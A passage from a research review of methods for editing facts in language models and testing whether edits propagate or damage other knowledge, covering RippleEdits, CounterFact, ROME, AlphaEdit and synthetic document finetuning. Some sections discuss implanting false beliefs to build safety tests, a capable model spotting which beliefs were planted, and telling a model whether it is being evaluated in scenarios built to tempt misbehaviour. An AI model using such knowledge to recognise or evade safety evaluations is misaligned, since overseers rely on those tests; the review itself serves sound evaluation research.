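Some labels follow from the meanings of words. If Carminowe is Prince's sibling, then Prince is Carminowe's sibling. A building in Rome is in whatever country contains Rome. The labels for questions about aliases and combined facts are equally safe, provided the facts combined with the edit are anchors.

Other labels depend on cause and effect. The paper's leading example is an edit to Lionel Messi's team that also changes his country of residence. That change is likely for Messi, but it may not hold for every footballer because a player can live far from the club. A specification could give the new country a high probability, or it could include "Messi lives near his club" as an anchor and require the change.

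At least one label is doubtful whether it requires the fact to change or to stay the same. Cohen and colleagues give the example rule that if B is A's sibling and C is B's mother, then C is A's mother. But in their example of relation specificity, giving Prince a new sibling should leave his mother unchanged. If Carminowe becomes Prince's sibling, Prince could acquire Carminowe's mother, Carminowe could acquire Prince's, or the two could share only a father. The edit doesn't settle this, so the right label is "open", with the added requirement that the answers about both men agree.

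Cohen and colleagues checked whether 200 random questions were grammatical and made sense. They counted a question as making sense if its subject and object were the right types of thing for the relation, such as two people for "sibling". All the questions met that standard, and 98.5% were grammatical. The check didn't cover whether the expected answer follows from the edit.

### Which questions count towards the score

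RippleEdits scores a model only on successful edits, where the model gives the new answer when asked directly. It also drops every question that the model got wrong before the edit. This is reasonable. If an edit makes Carminowe Prince's sibling, a model that couldn't give Carminowe's profession before the edit can't give it as the sibling's profession afterward.

The filter makes scores hard to compare, however, because each combination of model and method is tested on a different set of questions. For GPT-2, the filter kept only 29% of the questions about recent facts, while for GPT-3 it kept 94% of those about popular entities. A method that succeeds only on the easiest edits is scored only on questions about those edits.

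*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reran 100 of the edits about popular entities on several models, and the number that passed the filter ranged from 18 to 99. For each of two models, the researchers then compared two versions of an editing method on only the edits that both had made successfully. The two versions scored the same on logical generalization, but only eight or nine edits were left to compare. Testers should therefore report how many edits succeeded and compare methods on the same edits.

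The scoring is also lenient in places. An answer counts as correct if the expected name appears anywhere in the first 20 tokens. For preservation, naming any one of the old objects is enough, so a model that could name only one of Prince's siblings after the edit would pass.

### What the early scores showed

The original scores are now mainly of historical interest because they come from older models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Weight-editing methods averaged between 38% and 66%. In-context editing scored more than 10 points higher than ROME on GPT-NeoX and 29 points higher on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA.

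But the prompt began with "Imagine that", so the model had only to suppose that the statement was true, whereas ROME tries to change what the model takes to be true. The comparison shows that models could work out consequences better from a statement in the prompt than from an edit to their weights, but not that they believed the statement.

Edits about popular subjects were especially difficult. After false edits made with ROME, GPT-J answered 53.8% of the logical generalization questions correctly when the edits were drawn from across Wikidata, but only 5.5% when they were about popular entities. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because more facts depend on a popular entity. If so, an edit about the Eiffel Tower is a harder test than one about an obscure building.

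In most failures, the model did not give its old answer. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures for each of six combinations of model and method. The table shows the results for LLaMA.

| Method | Old answer | Evasive answer, such as "unknown" | Wrong or unrelated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 20.5% | 45% | 34.5% |
| Fact stated in the prompt | 11% | 71% | 18% |

In all six combinations, at least 68% of the failures were evasive or wrong answers. An edit can evidently disrupt a related belief without producing the answer that should follow. Some of the evasive answers may have been reasonable, because the benchmark has no "open" label. If someone asks a model to imagine that Bill Gates married a woman who died four centuries before his birth, "unknown" is a sensible answer to many questions about the couple.

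### Following longer chains

RippleEdits tests only facts within two steps of the edit, but *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found that edits turned some correct answers into wrong ones even five steps away.

When a question takes several steps, a wrong answer doesn't reveal which step failed. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) therefore tests each step separately as well as the whole question. For the tower, a tester would ask which city it is in, which country Rome is in, and which country the tower is in. If the model answers the first two correctly but still puts the tower in France, it has both facts but isn't combining them. If it no longer answers the second correctly, the edit has damaged an anchor.

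Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2025), in *ThinkEval*, tested whether a user could recover the old fact through a chain of related facts. They edited Llama 3 8B with AlphaEdit so that Harry Potter's school was Ilvermorny instead of Hogwarts. When asked directly, the model named Ilvermorny, but it still placed Harry in Gryffindor and placed Gryffindor in Hogwarts. Of 100 such chains from Harry Potter to Hogwarts, 80 still worked.

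To compute their measure, indirect fact recovery, they ask both models the questions on a route one at a time. R is the product of the probabilities that the original model gives the expected answer at each step, and R′ is the same product for the edited model. The score is a weighted average of R′/R over all the routes, where a route of n steps has weight 1/√n, so shorter routes count for more. In the Harry Potter case, the score was only 0.20 for the direct question, but 0.81 for two-step routes, 0.74 for three-step routes and 0.40 for five-step routes.

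Whether it is a failure for the edited model to still infer the old fact depends on the kind of edit. Baser and colleagues require that no chain of reasoning up to a chosen length lead back to the old fact. This suits a deletion, and also a correction if the old fact was never true. But if the edit records that Harry changed schools after his third year, the model should still be able to work out that he once attended Hogwarts. The specification also has to settle whether Harry leaves Gryffindor or Gryffindor moves to Ilvermorny with him.

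A low recovery score can also mean that an edit damaged facts it should have left alone, because any broken link in a chain lowers the score, whether or not that link should have changed. Baser and colleagues tested five methods on 1,406 chains of one to five steps. On Llama 3 8B, ROME scored 0.13 for recovery and AlphaEdit 0.51, where lower is normally better, but ROME also preserved fewer of the surrounding facts (0.69 against 0.89).

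### Questions with several right answers

Many relations have more than one object, and an edit may add some and remove others. *COMPKE* (Cheng, Kan and colleagues, 2025) contains 11,924 questions built around such edits. In one example, the edit adds San Francisco and New York to Los Angeles as filming locations for *Christine*. The model must then name the places where both *Christine* and *Pacific Heights* were filmed. *Pacific Heights* was shot in San Francisco and Los Angeles, so the answer changes from Los Angeles alone to both cities.

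The score averages how many of the newly correct answers the model gives and how many of the already correct answers it still gives. The table shows the best result for each type of method. Memory methods keep the edits in an external store.

| Model | Weight editing, one edit | Memory, one edit | Weight editing, 3,000 edits | Memory, 3,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.4 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
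| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.6 | 15.6 | 2.0 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.1 | 16.0 | 17.1 | 11.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Not possible | 47.1 | Not possible | 35.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | Not possible | 39.5 | Not possible | 31.7 |

The scores for weight editing overstate how well it works. When Cheng and colleagues read the answers from small models, they found that MEMIT had made the models repeat the new information in reply to almost any related question, which raises the score for new answers without any reasoning. Llama had the opposite problem, which the average score hides. After a single MEMIT edit, it gave only 4.9% of the new answers but 33.2% of the old ones that were still correct, so the edit may hardly have affected its reasoning.

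Before concluding that a model missed a consequence, a tester should also make sure that the question has only one reasonable reading. One version of the *Christine* question is "Where were the movies Christine and Pacific Heights filmed?" Many people would take this as a request for every location of either film and include New York, but the answer key contains only the two shared cities.

### Editing the consequences directly

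Developers could respond to poor scores by working out the consequences of an edit themselves and editing each one into the model. *ChainEdit* does this with logical rules. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (JNO) uses its lists of facts to change and facts to preserve to plan all the changes together before altering any weights.

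JNO first chooses a new internal representation vᵢ for each fact on the list of changes. It does so by minimizing

Σ −log P(oᵢ | vᵢ) + α Σ (1 + dᵢ)‖rᵢ‖² + β Σ sᵢⱼ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

The first sum is small when each representation leads the model to the intended answer oᵢ. In the second, rᵢ is the size and direction of the change, and dᵢ is larger when the model stores fact i close to a fact that has to stay, so JNO makes smaller changes there. The third sum keeps the new representations of two facts similar if the model stores those facts close together (a large sᵢⱼ), because one small weight change can't easily move them in different directions. Finally, JNO rejects an edit if the planned representations don't produce the intended answers, which happened with 3.7% of the edits in a test on Llama 3 8B.

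On the logical generalization questions in that test, AlphaEdit scored 60.5, AlphaEdit with ChainEdit's rules scored 62.7, and JNO scored 72.1. JNO's score includes refused edits. The researchers also gave AlphaEdit the same lists of related facts, which makes the comparison fairer than if they had given it only the edit itself.

These gains don't show that the model is better at inference, because the editor infers the consequences and enters them, as one would if the model were a database. If the benchmark and the editing method use similar rules, a high score may also mean only that the two sets of rules match. A test of inference has to use consequences that nobody entered.

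### Teaching the model how the change came about

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, took a different approach based on causal stories. They noticed that an edited model might say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, then correct itself to Paris a few sentences later. To provoke this, they gave the model both the old and the new answer and asked it to describe the subject before choosing. Across these prompts and direct questions, Llama-3.1-8B contradicted itself in nearly 30% of cases after AlphaEdit edits.

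They then took an unedited model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and made its answer begin with the new fact. The model then rejected the fact 95.6% of the time. When the prompt also explained how the change had happened, the rate fell to 6.6%. Li and colleagues treat the first figure as proof that inserting an isolated fact is inherently flawed. This goes too far, because an unedited model still has its old belief and can be expected to correct a false sentence at the start of its answer. The fall to 6.6% is more informative, because it suggests that the model accepts a new fact much more readily when the fact is presented as a recorded change than when it simply contradicts what the model knew.

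Their method, CODE, trains the model to answer as if it had read the story. It uses two copies of the model, a teacher that has the story in its prompt and a student that doesn't. The student first trains on some of the teacher's best explanations. It then writes its own answers, and training moves its probability for each next word towards the teacher's. Because the student trains on its own answers, it learns to recover from the mistakes it makes.

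The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on false edits from MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions that take two to four steps to answer. CaKE is an earlier method that trains on extra questions about the edit, so Li and colleagues also tested a version of CODE with similar extra data.

| Method | Correct, two steps | Correct, three steps | Correct, four steps | Contradicted itself (two-step set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
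| AlphaEdit | 14.0% | 13.5% | 5.0% | 29.4% |
| CODE | 67.0% | 59.0% | 61.0% | 6.5% |
| CaKE, with extra data | 69.3% | 61.0% | 72.5% | 14.3% |
| CODE, with extra data | 79.3% | 68.5% | 78.0% | 3.2% |

On Qwen-2.5-7B, CaKE was more accurate than CODE on two-step questions (87.8% against 77.3%), but it produced self-contradictions far more often (28.6% against 2.2%). A test that scored only final answers would have favoured CaKE.

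The story seems to have helped the two models in different ways. Without it, Llama's accuracy on two-step questions fell from 67.0% to 14.8%. Qwen's fell only from 75.3% to 62.0%, but its rate of self-contradiction rose from 5.8% to 54.4%.

When Li and colleagues added "Why?" to questions about successful false edits, the models gave the intended explanation between 66% and 87% of the time. The models had therefore learned the explanation along with the fact, which makes it a further edit. In the paper's example, the tower moves because of a diplomatic agreement. The specification for the tower forbids invented reasons, so its author would have to add a reason to it before using this method.

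### Testing how deeply a model believes a fact

All these tests ask for short factual answers. Slocum and colleagues tested something closer to belief, including how a model uses an implanted fact and whether it gives the fact up under pressure. They used 24 false facts at four levels of plausibility.

| Grade | Example | What the model has learned that conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|
| After the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing |
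| Before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Reports of the actual event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The researchers implanted one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B with each of three methods: prompting, AlphaEdit and SDF. To give prompting a fair chance, they had another model write 20 persuasive prompts for each fact and used the most effective one.

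Three tests measured whether the model used the fact. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they were:

- **Downstream tasks:** The model writes code for a smart oven, or a web page with a cake recipe.
- **Causal implications:** The model describes the safety rules about heat in a commercial bakery.
- **Fermi estimates:** The model makes a rough calculation of a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run.

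A second model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one better. With both prompting and SDF, the edited model usually applied the false fact, even to questions several steps removed from it. For example, a model trained on the inverse cube law changed its estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. The edits worked less well in the downstream tasks when the false fact was egregious. AlphaEdit did badly on all three tests, often implanting one part of a story and leaving the rest unchanged. Implanting a whole story was hard for this method because it was designed to link one subject to one object.

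The researchers also challenged the model's beliefs directly. They told it, "You were just finetuned on something false", and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. They asked it to find the errors in a passage that assumed the false fact. They also had it debate a second model for four turns, and the SDF models sometimes tried to persuade the other model with details from the universe context. Across these tests, models mostly abandoned the false facts given in prompts and mostly kept those taught by SDF, except for some of the egregious ones.

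In a separate experiment with six false facts, Slocum and colleagues made Qwen3-32B reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before it answered, but this did not consistently weaken its belief in them. In one case its reasoning mentioned that 350°F is common advice, and it still chose 450°F. When the model reached a conclusion early in its reasoning, it rarely changed it later.

A belief could also be firm in one setting and absent in another. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text. A tester who used only one of these formats could have reported complete success or complete failure, depending on the format.

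### Looking for the belief inside the model

Slocum and colleagues also used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. They trained one to distinguish true statements about general knowledge from false ones, then applied it to the implanted facts. After either prompting or SDF, the probe usually classified the implanted fact as true and the real one as false, except for the most egregious implanted facts.

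A more demanding probe gave a different result. The researchers put 20 false and 20 true facts into the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to separate the false ones from everything true. They tested each probe on a fact left out of its training. The probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods. They missed only SDF facts in the two most plausible grades: all of those dated after the training data and three of the five dated before it.

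A model may still believe a planted claim that a probe can detect. The probe might be responding to a side effect of the training, and the synthetic documents did contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. But a capable model that knew about SDF might use the same clue to identify which of its beliefs were planted, which matters if a safety test relies on one of them.

Two things could affect how much these tests reveal about scope. The judge skipped answers that did not clearly fit either version, so a model that hedged was scored only on its clear answers. A universe context also describes some implications of the fact, so if a generated document mentions bakery safety rules, a correct answer about them may come from recall rather than inference. A tester can check for this by searching the training documents for each consequence on the test.

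### One model that accepts any fact in its prompt

SDF requires another round of training for every new set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe any fact a researcher placed in a special tag in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, putting the relevant fact in the tag before each document.

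They counted a response as showing belief only if it relied on the fact and never mentioned the tag or the prompt as its source. On simple questions about facts not used in training, the original model met this standard 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after 10,000. The number of facts seems to have mattered more than the number of documents about each. In a smaller experiment with 40 facts, increasing the number of documents per fact from one to 500 raised the rate only from 21% to 32%.

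For facts that contradicted what the model already knew, the new method came close to ordinary SDF on causal implications and Fermi estimates. It did worse when a question assumed the true fact or a user pushed back. It also did worse on events that happened after the model's training data was collected, which ordinary SDF implants easily. The model had no knowledge of those events, so it tended to attribute them to the prompt.

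Crediting the prompt is a failure only for some purposes. A safety researcher who wants the model to treat the fact as its own knowledge has reason to penalize answers that do this. For a supposition, or for an in-context correction that names its source, an answer that includes "according to the information provided" may be correct under the specification.

A test question can also depend on an assumption that the test fact doesn't settle. One fact makes New York City the capital of Canada and places it in the Himalayas, and the test then includes a question about the highest national capital in North America. To give the expected answer, the model has to treat a city in the Himalayas as a North American capital. It could as reasonably place the city in Asia and exclude it.

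Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when it acted on the fact without naming the prompt as the source, either in its answer or in the reasoning before it. This raised the belief rate further, to the level of ordinary SDF on some tests. But the reward was almost the same as the measure of belief, so, as the researchers warn, the model may simply have learned to stop mentioning the tag, without believing the fact any more than before.

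They therefore examined the model's internal activity with a Jacobian lens, which translates activity in the middle of the network into the words it points towards. When the original model processed a false fact in the tag, words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared often. In the trained models, these words appeared about as rarely as they did for true facts. The reward didn't directly target this change, which supports the claim that the trained models weren't rejecting the fact internally.

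The method hasn't yet proved useful for safety tests. Sutradhar and Roger used the tag to tell a model whether it was being evaluated, in scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving. The tag had no clear advantage over putting the same text in an ordinary system prompt. For facts about the model's own situation, they measured only whether behaviour changed and made no claim about belief, because a model that goes along with such a statement can look just like one that believes it.

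## Testing whether unrelated beliefs stay put

A specification can use a single default instead of a long list of frame conditions, but testing that default is harder. Every locality test checks only a sample of the beliefs that should stay the same, so the same edit can look harmless or destructive depending on which questions the tester picks.

### What the two standard tests sample

Meng and colleagues built the CounterFact benchmark to test ROME. For each false edit, it includes ten questions about neighbouring subjects, meaning others for which the old answer is true. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, its neighbours are other things in Paris, such as the Louvre. The edited model passes a question if it still gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Rome". The share of questions it passes is the neighbourhood score, which many papers call specificity.

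The score does detect crude damage. When Meng and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to teach GPT-J each new fact, the score fell from 83.0% to 10.3%, because the model gave the new answer for nearly every neighbour. After ROME edits, the score was 78.9%.

But a model can pass and still be wrong. If it came to believe that the Louvre is in Lyon, it would pass as long as "Paris" remained more probable than "Rome". And because every neighbour shares the edited relation, all the questions for this edit are about where things are, so the test doesn't check whether the model's belief about the tower's height has changed.

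The other standard test, zsRE, pairs each edit with one unrelated question. Meng and colleagues tested seven editing methods on 10,000 of these pairs. GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of the unrelated questions correctly before editing and between 23.2% and 24.9% afterwards, depending on the method. But one of those methods, ordinary finetuning, cut the same model's neighbourhood score on CounterFact from 78.1% to 40.4%. Meng and colleagues concluded that the zsRE score is "not a sensitive measure of model damage", because damage is most likely on subjects related to the edited one and zsRE draws its questions from a huge range of facts. The score is also insensitive because the model got three quarters of the questions wrong before the edit, so it had no correct answers there to lose.

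### Stricter questions find more damage

In *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) tested ROME on the facts that CounterFact leaves out. They invented 200 entities linked by 50 relations and trained small networks with GPT-2's architecture until the networks reproduced about 99% of the facts. After each edit, they checked other facts about the same subject, and facts with the same relation but a different subject. The table gives the results for a set of facts in which a few entities have many connections and most have few, as in the real world.

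| Layers in the network | Same subject: old answer more probable than the new one | Same subject: network still gives the old answer | Same relation: network still gives the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 82.7% | 47.6% | 99.9% |
| 12 | 82.3% | 24.8% | 99.9% |
| 24 | 48.9% | 16.5% | 99.8% |

The edits hardly touched facts that shared only the relation with the edited fact, the group from which CounterFact draws its neighbours, but they damaged facts about the edited subject far more. A CounterFact-style comparison of two answers missed much of that damage. In the 12-layer network, the old answer ranked above the new one for 82% of same-subject facts, but the network still gave the old answer for only 25%.

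These networks learned only three-word facts, so the percentages may not hold for a language model. The direction of the effect is still a good reason to include questions about the edited subject, as RippleEdits does under "relation specificity". Damage also grew with the number of facts the network knew about the subject.

Another way to make the test stricter is to mention the edit. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, developed the hackathon project in which a prompt that mentioned the Louvre led an edited model to say that Obama was from Rome. They put the edited statement in front of each CounterFact question, so that a prompt might begin "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and then ask about the Louvre. They called the result CounterFact+. These are the neighbourhood scores for GPT-J:

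| Model | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83% | 63% |
| Finetuned, with a limit on the size of the change | 79% | 54% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |

The unedited model also did worse on the longer prompts, probably because models tend to repeat words they have just read, so the fair comparison is with the unedited model on the same questions. ROME scored 4 points below the unedited model on the original questions and 30 points below it on the stricter ones. The ranking of the methods also changed, with MEMIT doing best on CounterFact and limited finetuning doing best on CounterFact+, although limited finetuning is worse at making the edit hold when someone rephrases the question.

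The added sentence is a fair test because people sometimes mention a subject and then ask about something else. A model that fails only in this situation would still fail in ordinary conversations.

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also replaced the two-answer comparison with one that covers every possible next word. If P(w) is the original model's probability for the word w and P′(w) is the edited model's, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is:

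Σ P(w) log(P(w) / P′(w))

The divergence is zero if the edit changed nothing and grows as the model's probabilities before and after the edit differ more. It would register a shift from Paris to Lyon, or the higher probability of "Vatican" observed after an edit moved the Louvre to Rome. On GPT-J, stating the edit before the test prompt made the divergence about 5 times as large for ROME and 11 times as large for MEMIT, but only 1.6 times as large for limited finetuning.

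### How a weight edit reaches other facts

The mathematics of ROME explains why damage takes this form. ROME edits a matrix W, which serves as a memory in one layer of the network. When the model reads a subject's name, earlier layers turn it into a list of numbers k, called a key. The edited layer multiplies the key by W to get a value, v = Wk, which carries facts about the subject to later layers.

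To make an edit, ROME takes the subject's key kₑ and finds a value vₑ that leads the model to the new answer. It then looks for a new matrix W′ that satisfies W′kₑ = vₑ exactly and otherwise disturbs the memory as little as possible. The solution is:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ, where Λ = (vₑ − Wkₑ) / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ)

C = KKᵀ records how the keys K from a sample of Wikipedia text are distributed. The added term is a rank-one matrix.

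Multiplying both matrices by the key k of some other subject gives the side effect of the edit:

W′k − Wk = (vₑ − Wkₑ) × (kₑᵀC⁻¹k) / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ)

The first factor is the edit's change to the tower's own value. The second is a number that measures how similar the other key is to the tower's, from 1 for the tower itself to 0 for a key with nothing in common with it. The edit therefore pushes every other subject in the direction that leads to "Rome", or in the opposite direction, by an amount that depends on that subject's key.

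The edit is most likely to disturb other facts about the tower, because the key comes from the subject's name and is much the same whether the prompt asks about the tower's city or its height. ROME is designed to limit this by choosing a vₑ that barely changes how the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is a", but only for that prompt. The formula also helps explain the Obama example. Once a prompt contains the edited name, the layer produces the altered value at that point, and later layers can use it when predicting the text that follows.

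The size of the push is only part of the explanation, however. In Takahashi and colleagues' six-layer network for evenly connected facts, the push averaged 19.2 for same-subject facts and 3.8 for same-relation facts. In the 24-layer network that lost the most same-subject facts, the averages were 5.9 and 4.7.

### What AlphaEdit protects

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to rule out side effects on a chosen set of facts. They take the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and put them side by side in a matrix K₀. They then compute a projection matrix P that removes from any weight change Δ the part that would affect those keys, so that ΔPK₀ = 0. It follows that:

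(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The layer gives the same output as before for every stored key, however large the change is. Within this restriction, AlphaEdit chooses Δ to minimize

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

Here K₁ and V₁ are the keys and values of the new facts, and Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits. The first term is small when the edit works, the second keeps the change small, and the third protects earlier edits.

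A toy example with two-number keys shows how this protection affects everything else. The example takes C to be the identity matrix, so the similarity of two keys is their dot product, and it leaves out AlphaEdit's penalty on large changes. The last two columns give the change in each fact's value as a multiple of the change the edit needs.

| Fact | Key | ROME | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
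| A fact in the stored sample | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0 |
| A fact outside the sample | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 | 1.25 |

AlphaEdit doesn't change the stored fact, but it has only one direction left in which to make the edit. The third fact lies in that direction and changes more than the edited fact does. Real keys have thousands of dimensions, so many more directions remain, but the guarantee still covers only the stored keys and combinations of them. A fact outside the sample may be preserved, or it may change more than it would under ROME.

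The projection protects even the stored facts only approximately. With 100,000 keys, hardly any direction is completely unused, so Fang and colleagues treat a direction as free if the stored keys have very small components along it (an eigenvalue of K₀K₀ᵀ below 0.01). The sample also can't do much to protect other facts about the edited subject. If it contained the tower's height under nearly the same key as the tower's city, protecting the height would leave hardly any room to change the city. And since the altered value has to appear whenever the model reads the tower's name, the projection doesn't prevent the kind of failure that CounterFact+ tests for.

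Fang and colleagues' own results show the difference between the theorem and a locality test. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit's neighbourhood score on CounterFact was 67.9%, much better than MEMIT's 51.6% but well below the unedited model's 89.5%.

In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) got almost the same result and then kept editing the model. "Edit accepted" is the share of edits after which the new answer was more probable than the old one.

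| Number of edits | Llama 3 8B: edit accepted | Llama 3 8B: neighbourhood score | GPT-J: edit accepted | GPT-J: neighbourhood score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 89.5% | 15.7% | 83.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.3% | 69.0% | 99.8% | 75.7% |
| 5,000 | 49.0% | 49.5% | 48.3% | 51.4% |
| 10,000 | 69.4% | 52.9% | 97.8% | 62.2% |

Both measures compare two answers, so guessing would score about 50%. At 5,000 edits, neither model did better than that on the new facts or on the neighbours. Suresh and Hariharan could not say whether the later recovery, which was strongest in GPT-J, was real or a fault in the evaluation. They also found that the edited models wrote incoherent text, and could not establish whether the edits or the published code caused it.

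The edits also damaged abilities that no list of neighbours would cover. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama 3 8B fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 over 10,000 edits. Its score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones, dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits. In the 2,000-edit test on zsRE, however, the model's score on unrelated questions rose from 31.9% to 32.9%.

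AlphaEdit's performance also depends on the model's design. It worked well on Qwen2.5-3B, where 2,000 edits lowered the neighbourhood score only from 84.0% to 80.0%. On Gemma-2-2B, fewer than half the edits succeeded, yet the neighbourhood score fell from 86.1% to 55.2%. A failed edit can therefore do as much damage as a successful one, so locality tests should include failed edits, which RippleEdits drops.

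### Similarity inside the network

If side effects depend on keys, a fact's position inside the network should predict damage better than its meaning does. Three groups have tested versions of this idea.

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, compared gradients. The gradient of a fact shows which parameters would make the answer more probable if someone changed them slightly. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine similarity of the gradients of two facts:

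GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(a_y | q_y))

Here q is a question and a is its answer. The cosine is 1 if the two facts depend on the parameters in the same way and 0 if they have nothing in common. A tester can compute it before making an edit. On RippleEdits questions whose answers should change, GradSim had a Pearson correlation of up to 0.85 with success.

Gradient similarity also helps explain some strange errors. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients of a fact and its negation were very similar, so an edit to one changed the other. The models also tended to answer "Syria" when asked which language he speaks. The gradient for that wrong answer was closer to the edit's gradient than the gradient for "Arabic" was.

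However, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in the answer's probability on the RippleEdits locality questions, whose answers should stay the same. GradSim can indicate which consequences are likely to follow from an edit, but in this test it did not predict which other facts the edit would damage.

In *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether editing one fact damages a model's knowledge of others. They edited GPT-2 XL and measured how its perplexity changed on each of about 30,000 facts from a public knowledge graph, a database that links entities by their relations. Perplexity rises when a model assigns a sentence a lower probability. They grouped the facts by how many links separated them from the edited fact in the graph, and separately by how similar the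 model's internal representations of the two facts were. They call testing on the most similar facts Graphical Impact Evaluation (GIE).

Distance in the knowledge graph had no consistent relation to damage. After a single ROME edit, average perplexity fell by 2.2 for direct neighbours in the graph and rose by 4.7 for facts with no connection to the edit. When the researchers grouped the facts by similarity, perplexity rose by 1.0 for the closest facts and fell by 1.0 for unconnected ones, as one would expect if damage follows similarity. They report finding 90% of the total effect with GIE, using 10% of the computation.

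This evidence is suggestive at best. The figures above come from one edit to one old model, and the pattern reversed after 200 edits by ordinary finetuning. GIE can help a tester choose questions before an edit, but the tester has to make the edit to measure the damage. Wang and colleagues' remedy also comes after the edit, when it finds the facts that were damaged most and edits them back. Restoring five facts worked slightly better than restoring ten, because each repair is itself an edit that can damage other facts.

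The strongest results come from *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*. Its measure, CLaRE, takes the model's internal activity h at the last word of the subject's name, in the deepest of the layers thought to store facts, and compares two facts by cosine similarity:

CLaRE(i, j) = cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)

The researchers computed CLaRE on unedited models for 1,000 pairs of facts, each with one fact to edit and one to leave alone. They then made the edits with five methods on three models and measured how much the output for the second fact changed. The Spearman rank correlation between CLaRE and the size of the change was between 0.70 and 0.92, depending on the model, the editing method and the measure of change. For GradSim, the correlation on the same pairs was between 0.31 and 0.69.

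CLaRE also needs little enough storage to use on a large scale. For Llama 3 8B, it stores about 16 kilobytes per fact, while GradSim needs a gradient the size of the model, about 32 gigabytes. The researchers could therefore compare all 11,427 facts in their collection with one another. In GPT-J, the fact that Kate Winslet is a British citizen had a similarity above 0.7 with 1,257 others. One cluster of closely linked facts covered 397 subjects, and 88% of its links joined facts about different subjects. A list of neighbours chosen by meaning would miss most of those pairs.

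The correlations probably overstate how well CLaRE would do in practice. The researchers chose the pairs to cover a wide range of damage, which makes correlations look stronger than they would among random pairs. The paper also gives two sets of figures for what seems to be the same measurement on Llama 3, from 0.80 to 0.88 in one table and from 0.62 to 0.71 in another. CLaRE predicts how large a change will be, but not whether it is right, so a fact that should change with the edit may score as high as one that should stay the same. Nobody has yet shown that protecting the high-scoring facts makes an edit safer.

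### Losing the line between real and made-up

Synthetic document finetuning usually produces a firmer belief than weight editing, but it also trains the model on millions of words of invented text. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, found that the model became more likely to treat fictional and made-up things as real, even when the documents had nothing to do with them. They call this side effect reality drift, and neither CounterFact nor zsRE could detect it.

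Their documents described the habits of an AI system, such as promoting itself, and mentioned invented companies and products. After training, the researchers gave the model prompts such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional". They did this for real entities such as penicillin, well-known fictional ones, and names they had made up for the test.

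Before training, Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, a fictional company in the film *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance of being real, and afterwards it gave 53%. Averaged over four sets of documents, the gap between its belief in real entities and in made-up ones shrank from 87 percentage points to 31. The gap also shrank in Llama 3.3 70B, from 78 points to 23, so using a larger model did not prevent this.

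Probes of the model's internal activity also showed that real and made-up entities had moved closer together, but in the probe results this was mainly because the model had become less sure that real things were real. A locality test therefore needs to cover both kinds of entity, since a tester who asked only about penicillin, or only about the Tyrell Corporation, might miss the change.

One remedy is to start every training document with a tag that the model can associate with the invented world. This roughly halved the trained model's belief in fictional entities (from 52% to 26%) and made-up ones (from 59% to 28%). But it also weakened the intended effect of the training, lowering the model's score for showing the habit described in the documents by 13 points on average.

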